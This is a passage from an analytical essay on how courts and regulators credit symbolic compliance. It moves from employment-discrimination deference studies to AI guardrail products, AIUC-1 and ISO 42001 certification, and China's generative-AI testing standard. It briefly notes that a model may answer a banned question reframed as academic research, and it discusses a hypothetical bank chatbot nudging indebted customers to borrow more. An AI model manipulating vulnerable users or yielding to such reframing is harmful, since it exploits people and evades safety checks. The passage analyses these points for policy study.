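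An employer can still win when a court examines its compliance structure. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a teacher said the district had forced him to retire because of his age. The district said it had followed its discipline policy after students complained about his obscene and abusive speech. The court reviewed his warnings, found that the district had followed the process properly, and ruled for the district on the age claim. The researchers did not count this as deference. They also didn't count an opinion as deference if it analyzed a structure only minimally, and they didn't assess whether the judge's analysis was correct, so their figures probably understate how often courts accepted weak structures.

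In some cases, judges had a legal reason to consider an employer's policies. Under the Supreme Court's 1998 decisions in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, an employer can defend itself against a claim of harassment by a supervisor if the harassment did not lead to a concrete action such as dismissal or demotion. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities the employer provided. A policy and a complaints procedure are the obvious evidence on both points. The "reasonable" standard allows a judge to examine them closely, though *Leopold* shows that a court may accept them with little scrutiny.

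These two decisions can't explain most of the deference in the sample, which ended only a year after them. Edelman and colleagues also found deference more likely in disparate treatment cases, where an employee typically has to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, than in harassment cases, where legal doctrine made policies directly relevant. They explain that judges who can't observe intent look for outward signs of a rational, fair employer. Deference was also more likely when the employee who sued lacked clout.

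### How often judges deferred, and who won

Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to study how deference changed over time and how it related to case outcomes. District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In circuit courts, they found no deference before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. The average opinion in the sample dates from 1990, so the early figures are based on fairly few cases. Even in the late 1990s, most opinions contained no deference, either because no structure mattered to the case or because the judge examined the ones that did.

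Across the whole period, judges deferred to an average of 0.40 structures per opinion without examining them, examined and approved 0.22, and examined and rejected 0.20. They therefore accepted about half of these structures without examination and rejected nearly half of those they examined. Judges presumably look hardest at structures that a plaintiff has given them reason to doubt, so the unexamined ones may have been better on average. But the high rejection rate among examined structures gives little reason to assume that an unexamined one works.

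To relate deference to results, Krieger and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors relate to a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether the plaintiff won at least a partial victory, which happened in 43% of cases. Leaving out the control variables, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant − 1.10 × D − 1.19 × A + 4.23 × I

Here p is the plaintiff's probability of winning something, D is the number of structures the judge deferred to, A is the number the judge examined and found adequate, and I is the number the judge examined and found inadequate. The odds of winning are p / (1 − p), so an even chance means odds of 1. One more deferral multiplies the odds by e^(−1.10), or about 0.33, so a plaintiff with an even chance would drop to odds of one to three, or a 25% chance.

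| What the judge did with one structure | Coefficient | Plaintiff's odds multiplied by | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | −1.10 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | −1.19 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | +4.23 | 69 | 99% |

Deference to a structure was therefore associated with almost as bad a result for the plaintiff as a finding that the structure was adequate. Allowing for sampling error, the 25% could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 31%, a range that includes the 23% for structures that passed an examination. The effect of deference also accumulates in this model, so two instances would reduce an even chance to about 10%.

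The model controls for the plaintiff's race, sex and occupation, the type of court, the stage of the case, the legal theories and the year. Controlling for the year matters because deference and employer victories both became more common over time and could have looked connected for that reason alone. When the researchers gave each year its own baseline, the result for deference hardly changed.

### Whether judges had already decided

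A judge who has decided that the employer should win might mention its policies only to make the opinion look better supported. Deference would then be a by-product of the decision. The last row of the table is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because a 69-fold change in the odds looks too big to be the influence of one finding among many. It looks more like the same conclusion recorded twice, and this could be partly true of deference as well.

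Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that written opinions can't show whether the deference or the decision against the employee came first, but they offer several checks. If conservative judges were using compliance structures as an excuse to rule against employees, accounting for judges' politics should shrink the coefficient for deference. It stayed almost the same, at −1.11. Deference went with a larger drop in plaintiffs' chances before liberal judges. On a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), one deferral was associated with a fall in the plaintiff's odds of winning to about a fifth of their previous level for a judge at −0.5, and to about half for a judge at +0.5. The researchers suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by the outward signs of due process. This difference between judges is less secure than the main result, since it falls just short of statistical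 significance when the lip-service cases no longer count as deference.

Another check compares each judge's opinions with that judge's other opinions. The coefficient is −1.17 for the 198 judges with more than one opinion in the sample, so a judge's stable leaning towards employers can't explain the pattern.

One test of whether judges defer deliberately uses summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. When an employer asks for one, the judge must not draw inferences against the employee, such as inferring from a policy that the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Krieger and colleagues think judges are unlikely to knowingly break this Supreme Court rule to disguise a decision made on other grounds, especially district judges, whom a higher court can reverse. If deference were mainly a deliberate tactic, it should be rare in these cases or unconnected with the result.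 But in 450 opinions on such requests in disparate treatment cases, the coefficient relating deference to the result was −1.18.

These checks make deliberate strategy an unlikely explanation, but they don't account for the strength of each employee's case. An employee with weak evidence is more likely to lose, and may also have a lawyer without the time or money to investigate the employer's policy, which leaves the judge little to examine. The model includes some signs of a plaintiff's resources, such as backing from a government agency or public interest group, but no direct measure of the evidence's quality. A judge who sincerely thinks a case is weak may also cite the policy without intending to mislead. So the drop from 50% to 25% shouldn't be read as the number of plaintiffs who lost because of deference.

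Some experimental evidence also suggests that compliance structures can change how fair people think an organization is. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues, who gave people descriptions of invented organizations. When a description mentioned diversity structures, white people and men judged the organization fairer to minorities and women, even when the facts showed that it had disadvantaged those groups. Judges may resist this better than most people, but the study shows that the effect Edelman describes is psychologically realistic.

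Krieger and colleagues argue that their theory doesn't depend on which came first. If employers keep winning in opinions that praise unexamined policies, other employers will conclude that unexamined policies protect them. This seems right as far as employers' incentives go. A bank's lawyers would read a ruling that credited an untested guardrail the same way, whatever had persuaded the judge.

### Whether the structures deserved the credit

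If most compliance structures worked, a busy court could sensibly save time by deferring to them. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested seven popular diversity programmes in 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined the workplaces' annual reports to the government on staff by race and sex with interviews about when each programme began and ended.

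White men's share of management jobs fell from 81% to 61% in the average workplace over those years, so a before-and-after comparison would have made almost any programme look effective. Kalev and colleagues therefore compared each workplace with itself over time while allowing for the general trend in each year. They also adjusted for many other changes, such as those in the workplace's size and the mix of people in its labour market. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group while a programme was in place.

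| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

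The most effective programmes made a particular person or group responsible for progress. These include affirmative action plans, which set yearly goals and normally put a member of staff in charge of them. The absolute improvements were modest but real, which is evidence that compliance structures are not always for show. A diversity committee raised black women's share of management jobs from 1.4% to 1.8% in the average workplace that set one up, and white women's share from 23.0% to 26.2%.

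Diversity training did badly on average, and its results depended heavily on whether a company had federal contracts. Among companies without them, the odds of a manager being a white woman fell by about 9% after training began, and the odds for black women fell by about 11%. Among federal contractors, which have affirmative action duties and typically put someone in charge of meeting them, the odds rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for black men, and barely changed for black women. So a judge who knew only that a company offered diversity training could not tell whether to expect better or worse results.

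The study is a limited test of what courts were doing. It measures who became a manager, not whether a company discriminated against a particular employee. Companies also chose their own programmes, so an unmeasured change, such as a new chief executive, might explain both a new committee and the promotions that followed. Kalev and colleagues ran several tests for this kind of problem, and their results held up.

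Most of the seven programmes are also not the structures that came up most often in court. A closer match is one of the study's control variables, which counts formal personnel policies such as performance evaluations, written job descriptions and internal job postings. The average workplace had about five of them. Each additional policy was associated with odds about 1.5% lower for black women and black men, and with no clear change for white women. The effect is small and was not the study's main subject, so it is weak evidence that such policies harm anyone. But it gives a judge no reason to treat them as a sign of fair treatment.

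Like guardrails, these structures become weaker evidence once careless firms adopt them too. Suppose half of all employers are fair, and at first 40% of the fair ones and 10% of the unfair ones have a grievance procedure. An employer with a procedure then has an 80% chance of being fair. After lawyers have recommended grievance procedures to everyone, 95% of fair employers and 85% of unfair ones have one. An employer with a procedure now has only a 53% chance of being fair, barely above the 50% for all employers. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred more to structures as they became more widely accepted. If unfair employers were catching up with fair ones as in this example, judges were relying more on structures even as having one became weaker evidence of fairness.

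### Regulators and inspections

The bank in the earlier example was answering a regulator, which may deal with the same firm for years and can publish its own view of what compliance requires. A judge usually sees an employer in a single dispute and depends on the evidence the two sides bring. In *Leopold*, the EEOC's guidelines set a higher standard than the court did. They called for a promise of protection from retaliation and a way to complain without going through the harasser, and the employer's policy had neither.

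*Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) argues that Edelman's theory neglects regulators' role in deciding what rules mean. It examines how British financial firms responded to Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative by the Financial Services Authority, then the country's main financial regulator. "Fairly" is as open-ended as "discriminate", and the regulator and the firms' professionals shaped its meaning together. Edelman's theory might lead one to expect the professionals to decide the meaning and the regulator to go along. The two sides agreed on some points and fought over others, which affected how the rules worked in practice. The case shows that regulators needn't simply accept whatever firms have adopted. But it covers only one initiative, and a regulator and an industry can also agree on a lenient interpretation.

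Regulators can also encourage symbolic compliance. Krieger and colleagues warn agencies against urging employers to adopt policies and procedures without using tangible measures to check their effect. They are partly criticizing legal scholars who want the law to reward employers for designing their own compliance systems. This approach works only if courts can tell an effective system from a cosmetic one, and the record of deference suggests they often don't try.

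*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might become effective. Evidence from pollution control offers part of an answer. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept public commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

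Surveillance and threats affect a firm differently. A firm that commits itself under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, and announcing the commitment can be enough for that. If the firm expects regular inspections, it knows that someone will find out whether it did what it promised. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

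The employment data fit this reasonably well. Kalev and colleagues found that holding a federal contract, which brings affirmative action duties, did not by itself increase any of the three groups' share of management. But compliance reviews, in which federal officials check whether a contractor is meeting those duties, raised the odds of a manager being a white woman or a black man by about 8% each. Only about a third of the contractors ever had a review. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by increases for all three groups, including about 15% for white women, so the courts had some influence even while many judges deferred.

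When an agency settles a case, it often requires the offending firm to set up new policies and procedures. Krieger and colleagues suspect that these prevent less discrimination than people think. Short and Toffel's results also cast doubt on this remedy, because they found the least follow-through when firms had bad records and when they were acting under threat, and a firm settling a case is in both situations. A bank ordered to install a guardrail after its chatbot harmed customers would be too, so the regulator would have particular reason to come back and test the guardrail.

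## How vendors, standards bodies and buyers turn responsible AI into a feature list

The employers Edelman studied mostly relied on lawyers and personnel managers to turn a vague law into procedures. A bank with a chatbot can buy much of that work. Law firms publish guides, vendors sell guardrails named after statutes, standards bodies and startups offer certification schemes, and business customers and insurers ask for the results. All of them need items that someone can write down and check.

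One of the bans in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is a good example to follow through this process. It covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Suppose again that the bank's assistant chats every evening for a month with a customer who has money troubles, each time encouraging them to borrow a little more. Whether this breaks the ban depends on what the assistant wrote, what the customer borrowed, whether they would have borrowed anyway, and how much harm the debt did.

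### From a ban to a software package

Lawyers usually interpret the duty before anyone builds anything. In *Beyond the AI Act* (2026), an 80-page guide from the Portuguese law firm VdA, the first numbered question in the chapter on designing AI systems is whether the law requires a system to have particular features. The guide puts prohibited practices under that heading. The question is sensible for designers, who have to decide what to build before there are any customers. But it moves attention from the borrower's debt, which doesn't exist yet, to the software's properties.

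Vendors answer the designer's question with products. In *EU AI Act Compliance Just Got Easier* (2025), F5, which sells networking and security software, announces a guardrail package for Article 5. The package has four guardrails, for manipulation, social scoring, surveillance and the harvesting of biometric data such as faces. For chatbots, F5 describes the manipulation risk as "emotionally suggestive or coercive language". This replaces the legal question of what a customer was led to do with a question about wording, which a classifier can score. The classifier could miss the bank's assistant, which could be warm and accurate every evening without writing anything coercive, and flag an honest fundraising appeal for its emotionally suggestive language.

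F5 says it evaluated the guardrails on 2,698 examples and calls the result "high-accuracy", but gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate. The "audit-ready documentation" it promises is a log of flagged incidents, which, like the bank's dashboard, leaves out whatever the filter missed.

F5 acknowledges that the package doesn't cover the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and presents it as a first step for companies that have done nothing yet. Its sales material makes stronger claims. One sales brief says F5's ready-made guardrails "align with" the AI Act and two privacy laws, and give compliance teams "confidence that AI operations meet regulatory requirements". Tom Johnson, F5's product and privacy counsel, writes in *Scaling responsible AI with F5 AI Guardrails and F5 Red Team* (2025) that the guardrails help organizations satisfy their requirements now, and that customers can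 put the controls to work "in a few clicks". Employers' lawyers had reason to recommend procedures that were easy to set up, and a vendor's lawyer also has reason to recommend the ones the vendor sells.

The software company Red Hat, which promotes F5's product alongside its own, says the package "isn't a policy checklist" but active enforcement. The distinction is fair, but the filter enforces F5's definition of manipulation, and a bank that wants to know how well it matches the legal definition has to work that out itself.

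Competitors offer similar features. *Foundation Guardrails for the EU AI Act* (Ahlawat, 2025) announced ready-made Article 5 guardrails from the vendor Dynamo AI in January 2025, shortly before the bans took effect. In August, F5 called its package the first runtime guardrail suite aligned to the Act's most critical requirements. The lists differ; Dynamo AI's includes criminal risk assessment and emotion recognition, for example. A rival can quickly match a feature's name without matching its miss rate, and buyers who compare products by feature names will not notice the difference.

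### What the certificates list

Certificates could correct for this, because an outsider checks the company's claims. The two that matter most here check different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organization's AI management system, the policies, roles and processes that govern its use of AI. It combines mandatory clauses with an annex of 38 controls (Gierl, 2026, *ISO 42001*). According to SureCloud, a compliance software vendor, the organization writes a statement explaining whether each control applies and why. Auditors look closely at those reasons. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for the standard, *Information technology*, includes monitoring, measurement and internal audit, so a certified bank should be measuring something. But the certificate covers the management system, not the chatbot's behaviour. A bank could probably earn it with a well-run process for reviewing AI risks,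 even if nobody had thought to test whether the chatbot pressures customers to borrow.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that the startup launched in 2025 with $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. In July 2026, AIUC sent the standard to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, with its consultation response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. That version has 51 requirements in force. Under each one, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and, in many cases, others that it "may" add.

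| Requirement | "Should" | "May" |
|---|---|---|
| B005: filter inputs in real time | Use automated moderation tools to filter inputs before they reach the model | Evaluate the filter's performance, including false positives and negatives |
| C003: prevent harmful outputs | Filter harmful content and restrict high-risk advice | Detect bias; evaluate the controls with performance metrics |
| C010: outside testing for harmful outputs | Appoint qualified assessors, test at least every quarter, record results and fixes | None listed |

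Having a filter is therefore a core control under B005 and C003, while measuring how well it works is an extra. myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, a third-party copy of AIUC-1's evidence list, marks the whole of B005 as optional and gives its frequency as every 12 months. The typical evidence for the core control is a screenshot of the moderation tool, its rules and its thresholds. A screenshot is better evidence than a ticked box because an auditor can see whether the settings are strict, but it doesn't show the filter's miss rate.

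Legal compliance is also a single item among the 51 requirements. Under E012, a company must identify the regulations that apply to it, write down how it complies, and review this every six months. A bank's whole effort to comply with the AI Act could fit under this requirement.

The quarterly outside tests are the best reason to think that AIUC-1 is more than symbolic. The audit firm LRQA, which works with the scheme, describes thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The harms to test for under C010 include deception and high-risk advice, and C012 requires similar tests for high-risk outputs that the company defines itself. A bank that listed "encourages customers in difficulty to borrow" could have outsiders test for it. If the bank didn't think to list it, simulated attacks might not reveal the problem, because it can occur with borrowers who aren't attacking the system. The published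 requirements also don't set a maximum miss rate for passing.

The certificate's value to a buyer depends partly on its scope. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest ones. But Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. The company also picks its own auditor. Zeltser's biggest concern is that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt their own business.

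AIUC discloses its commercial interest to regulators, and it proposed that the Financial Stability Board tell banks that a supplier's certificates do not by themselves demonstrate that a particular use of AI is properly configured and controlled. Companies that sell audits and advice describe the certificate more favorably. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises to help organizations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" to deploy. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says a certificate shows that an organization "takes AI governance seriously" and has implemented and tested its controls. A buyer who reads only these pages may not learn of AIUC's caveat.

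Standards and products also shape each other. HITRUST, which certifies information security, lists sources that discuss each of its AI security requirements. For one requirement, the list includes OWASP, a nonprofit security organization, and a control from the software vendor Databricks called "Implement LLM guardrails". Vendors' documents are worth reading because vendors see a lot of attacks, but a vendor naturally describes good practice in terms of things it can build. Vendors also build products from standards. In *The AI Agent Security Standard. Now Enforceable as Code*, Aguardic offers to turn 49 AIUC-1 requirements into 64 rules in its software. Of the 17 requirements it shows as a sample, it marks 13 as covered. A bank could then buy such a product and use its records as evidence that the bank meets the standard.

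### Thirty-one items, seventeen "met directly"

A company that has to follow several laws and standards can save work with a crosswalk, a table that matches the items in one document with those in another. For example, the US standards agency NIST hosts a crosswalk between its own AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, maps the Act to the AI Adoption Controls Framework and divides the parts of the Act that the framework addresses into 31 items. The framework's Level 3 controls meet 17 items directly, other controls partly meet 13, and one item is deliberately out of scope.

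All of Article 5 is a single item, "Do not use AI for any prohibited practice", which is among the 17. The control that meets it screens each proposed use of AI against the banned practices before approval. At the bank, a reviewer would read a proposal for an assistant that answers questions about accounts and loans, see no plan to manipulate anyone, and approve it. The control would have worked as written, though the evening conversations might begin months later. "Met directly" means that the control's wording addresses the item's wording, not that a particular company obeys the law. Saxton reached the number without information about any company or customer.

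Saxton's notes include caveats that the headline figures of 17 and 31 leave out, but the figures are much easier to copy into a presentation. In the notes, for instance, Saxton explains that the duty to follow a provider's instructions for high-risk AI is only partly met, because no control requires the company to build those instructions into its approvals, staff guidance and monitoring. Saxton also marks five of the 31 mappings as medium confidence.

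The numbers also depend on how someone divides the law into items. The Art of Service, which sells compliance material, counts 43 controls in the same Act. If Saxton had split one of the directly met items into three, the score would have risen from 17 out of 31 (55%) to 19 out of 33 (58%) without any company doing anything differently. Every item also counts the same, so training staff in AI literacy adds as much to the score as avoiding every banned practice.

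Coverage percentages have the same weakness. In *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, Braidwood (2026) estimates that ISO/IEC 42001 covers roughly 70–80% of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Braidwood, who runs a company in this market, also warns of critical gaps. A bank with 75% coverage could still lack the requirement that would have protected its customers.

The Art of Service sells *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 EU AI Act* (2026), a $299 crosswalk "in a form you can hand to an assessor". The publisher examined 88 possible matches and rejected none, which it acknowledges is unusual. The crosswalk compares the law with the standard, and the bank's certificate compares the standard with the bank's processes, so neither comparison examines the bank's chatbot itself.

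### What buyers and insurers find out

A university buying an AI assistant may send the supplier HECVAT, a security questionnaire that many American universities use. According to HECVAT Pro's *User Input Validation for AI Systems*, one question is how the supplier checks what users type before it reaches the AI. This is better than asking whether the supplier checks, because the supplier has to describe what it does. But the supplier can describe a guardrail product and its settings without knowing how many harmful messages get through.

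Auditors may not add much to that answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* suggests checking that contracts with AI vendors contain legal compliance clauses and that the customer carried out internal reviews. These are reasonable checks on paperwork, but a bank could pass both without anyone reading a conversation.

Some buyers may settle for even less detail. Aguardic, a vendor that would benefit, predicts that they will ask suppliers "are you AIUC-1 certified?" in the way they now ask for a SOC 2 report, an established type of security audit. The forecast is plausible because a buyer assessing 50 suppliers has little time for long answers. Buyers would then accept a "yes" instead of looking at the tests, their results and the choice of which agent to certify.

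Insurers have more reason to care about results because they pay for some of the harm. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained cover for its agents through the certificate, and quotes AIUC's chief executive on leading insurers' confidence in the approach. LRQA describes the policy as the world's first for AI voice agents. If so, the insurers can't have had much claims history for such agents, and their confidence probably rested mainly on the tests and controls.

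As claims come in, insurers could learn which guardrails go with fewer losses and set premiums accordingly, so insurance may recover some of the information that the earlier steps discarded. But an insurer learns only about losses that lead to claims. If the assistant pushed 200 customers into debts they couldn't afford and three won compensation, the insurer would record three losses and miss the 197 customers still paying interest.

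### Responsible-AI work inside companies

Research suggests that people who manage AI risks inside companies often notice harms that outsiders' lists leave out, but have trouble getting anyone to act. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. (The lead author has the same name as the product manager who announced Dynamo AI's guardrails.) The paper is an early application to AI of the sociology behind legal endogeneity, using Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. It examines the effect of compliance structures on products, but not how courts treat those structures.

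The interviewees were fairly good at making their work routine, through release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but worse at changing products. They had no authority over product teams, which had their own goals and deadlines, and they found it hard to convey harms that hadn't happened yet. Their best arguments were that regulation required a change or that the change would improve the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics" because other concerns got little attention.

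At the bank, an employee worried about leaked card numbers could use both arguments, but one worried about the assistant's friendly encouragement to borrow would have a harder time, because the assistant's answers are accurate and the bank makes money by lending. Twenty-six interviews can show how this filtering happens but not how common it is, and banks that buy AI may differ from technology companies that build it.

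Privacy law had already produced similar results. As Ahlawat and colleagues recount, the privacy scholar Ari Waldman argues that technology companies limit their privacy staff's involvement with products, so that even committed staff serve the company's interest in collecting data. The companies also produce extensive documentation and follow procedures that don't require any particular result. Privacy vendors' software could reinforce this. A vendor that designs the form a company uses to assess new products decides which questions the company's privacy staff will answer, and the company may look no further once the form is complete. Guardrail vendors are in the same position when they choose the categories on a settings page.

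The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing this work. They found that awareness has grown, the work has become more professional, and companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines. But staff still often lack training and support from their organizations, and the tools are poorly tailored to particular products and industries. They recommend moving beyond "isolated tools or compliance artifacts" that mainly assess a model's outputs, and call for regulation that puts substantive accountability ahead of procedure. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells guardrails, so this advice doesn't obviously favour their employer.

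The review can't establish whether the tools reduced harm, because 106 of its 161 studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about how staff describe their work than about how that work affects customers.

Frimpong (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that more regulation of AI can leave organizations with less control over it. Frimpong describes four mechanisms: authority gets scattered across departments, symbolic structures multiply, control passes to outside vendors, and the organization becomes less able to act. The point about vendors fits guardrails well, since a bank is responsible for its chatbot but AWS can update the detection models behind the filter.

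Frimpong offers these ideas as exploratory propositions and does not test them. A test might compare similar banks under heavier and lighter regulation and measure how quickly each could change or switch off a system that went wrong. Short and Toffel found that industrial facilities were more likely to keep their promises under heavy surveillance, which points the other way and suggests that the effect of regulation may depend on whether anyone inspects.

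### When compliance costs almost nothing

Producing all these documents used to take expensive professionals. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025) that AI will drive the cost close to zero. Ohm goes through the AI Act's obligations, including technical documentation, risk assessments, summaries of datasets and staff training, and finds that AI can wholly or partly automate every one. Saxton's crosswalk is consistent with this argument, because Saxton drafted it with AI assistance on November 9, 2026 and finished reviewing it the next day.

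The argument depends on Ohm's definition of compliance, which covers interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing reports but explicitly excludes the changes in behaviour or system design that a law is meant to bring about. Under this definition, the bank could automate the report on its assistant, but it would still have to give up some lending to stop the assistant from encouraging people to borrow.

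Ohm mostly welcomes the change, because companies could no longer object that a good law's paperwork is too expensive. But Ohm warns that lawmakers might write rules too complex for people to understand, and that the growing exchange of complicated rules and automated responses could create opportunities for fraud.

A thorough compliance file that took months to prepare was at least weak evidence of effort. If AI can write one overnight, regulators will learn about as little from it as they did from a grievance procedure once nearly every employer had one.

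Cheap automation also makes testing cheaper. F5 reports that its testing tool's database gains more than 10,000 new attack prompts every month, and a bank could use a language model to write thousands of test messages in Polish. Whether a bank spends the savings on more documents or more tests will depend largely on what its regulator and customers ask to see. Some checks will stay expensive. Ohm notes that AI can't fully automate compliance with rules that require people to deal with one another, such as a duty to consult users. Phoning borrowers to ask what the assistant told them is another example.

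### Why a small deployer may still want a list

A credit union with 30 employees and no AI specialist can't work out on its own what Article 5 means for its chatbot. Without a list, it might do nothing. Deng and colleagues found that even people in this line of work often lack training, which makes this worry more serious. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme for basic computer security is based on a similar argument for a usable minimum standard.

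Good lists also contain knowledge that a small organization wouldn't have. Shared guidance on filtering from FINOS, the financial industry's open-source foundation, explains that once a company converts internal documents into the numerical form that AI search uses, ordinary security tools can hardly inspect them, so the company should remove sensitive material beforehand. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, defends AIUC-1 similarly. It argues that the requirements are "testable safeguards" that an outsider can verify, and that they cover the risk of an agent revealing one customer's data to another, which SOC 2 handles only at the level of infrastructure.

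Some items on these lists also resemble the employment programmes that worked best in Kalev and colleagues' study, those that made somebody responsible for progress. Under AIUC-1, companies are supposed to name someone who must approve important changes to an AI system, including adding or removing guardrails. At the bank, that would make it harder to remove a filter without anyone noticing.

A common vocabulary could even help preserve information about harm. AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions classify AI incidents and near misses in the same way. Each record would include what failed, how and when someone detected it, and the consequence, such as customer harm or financial loss. Regulators could then compare banks by what happened to their customers as well as by which products they had installed. But an incident is recorded only if someone notices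 it, so the borrower's evening conversations would be missing unless the borrower complained or someone at the bank checked for problems.

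## What AI laws and regulators accept as compliance

A bank with a guardrail, a certificate and a finished crosswalk must still comply with the laws that apply to its chatbot, and laws differ in what they require firms to show. A Chinese standard names the features an AI service needs and sets a minimum number of test questions. The European Union gives legal credit for following certain technical standards, and its ban on some image generators, in force since December 2026, applies only if their safeguards are inadequate. Texas protects firms that find their own violations. British data protection law leaves the bank responsible for its customers' data whatever software it buys.

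### China's quotas and pass marks

Legislators have explicitly required filters before, as when American law made internet subsidies for schools and libraries conditional on having a web filter. The most detailed list of AI risks is in GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to promoting obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful content in fields such as medicine and finance.

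An appendix of reference methods sets numerical minimums for addressing these risks. A provider should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. It should also have at least 2,000 questions for testing whether answers are safe, at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer.

An assessor can count keywords quickly, but the count is a poor guide to coverage. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks, which makes 2,500. The provider can choose the other 7,500 freely and could, for example, add variant spellings. The minimums cover only those two groups, so a bank's library could meet them without any keywords about insider trading.

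The appendix also describes how an assessor should check the service.

| What the assessor checks | Method | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answers are safe | People judge answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software judges answers to at least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks, in both tests |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | People put at least 300 questions to it | It refuses at least 95% |
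| Whether the model answers what it should | People put at least 300 questions to it | It refuses at most 5% |
| Whether the service detects harmful input from users | The assessor reads the technical documents | The documents describe a detection mechanism |

The 5% limit on wrong refusals is unusual and valuable because a system that refuses everything would fail it. Having any pass mark is unusual. New York City's bias-audit law, for example, requires employers to have their hiring software audited but sets no score the software must reach.

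The 90% applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, which it defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A provider therefore can't rescue an unsafe model by adding an output filter. If 15% of the raw answers are unsafe, the model fails, even if a guardrail would have caught every one of them. (The refusal tests also concern "the model", but the standard doesn't repeat the definition there, so it is less clear whether a refusal by a separate filter would count.)

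Testing the raw model makes sense because someone can misconfigure a filter or switch it off, but the test doesn't measure what users receive. Suppose one service has no output filter, and its model gives unsafe answers to 8% of the test questions. Another service's model gives unsafe answers to 15%, but a filter catches 95% of those. The first service would pass this test and the second would fail, even though users would see 8 unsafe answers per 100 questions from the first and fewer than one from the second.

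The standard still requires providers to use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" messages from users, and to announce when they will suspend someone who keeps sending them. Although the standard tests the model by its results, the assessor checks only that providers have a way to detect these messages, by reading documents and without calculating a miss rate (last row of the table). A guardrail product would therefore help a provider in China, and would probably be enough to meet the detection requirement.

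Some of the other checks go beyond reviewing documents. The assessor interviews the staff who monitor the service to see whether they understand their job, and looks for records showing that their monitoring improved the service. An auditor could do the same at a bank by asking who reads the guardrail's log and what they changed because of it.

### Tests that a firm writes for itself

Each provider writes its own test questions, and the pass marks are only as demanding as those questions. Bit Wise's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that under the 2024 draft of the standard, developers could run the tests themselves or hire an agency of their choice. According to people in the industry, almost nobody hired one. The tests also used plain questions, without any attempt to trick the model. A model might refuse a direct question about a banned subject but answer the same question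 when a user presents it as academic research.

A provider could make the test easier to pass by writing easy questions or by training the model on them. The final standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then testing again. This is sensible engineering, but the assessment methods don't include checking whether the practice questions reappear in the final test. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the same problem in its Russian-language test.

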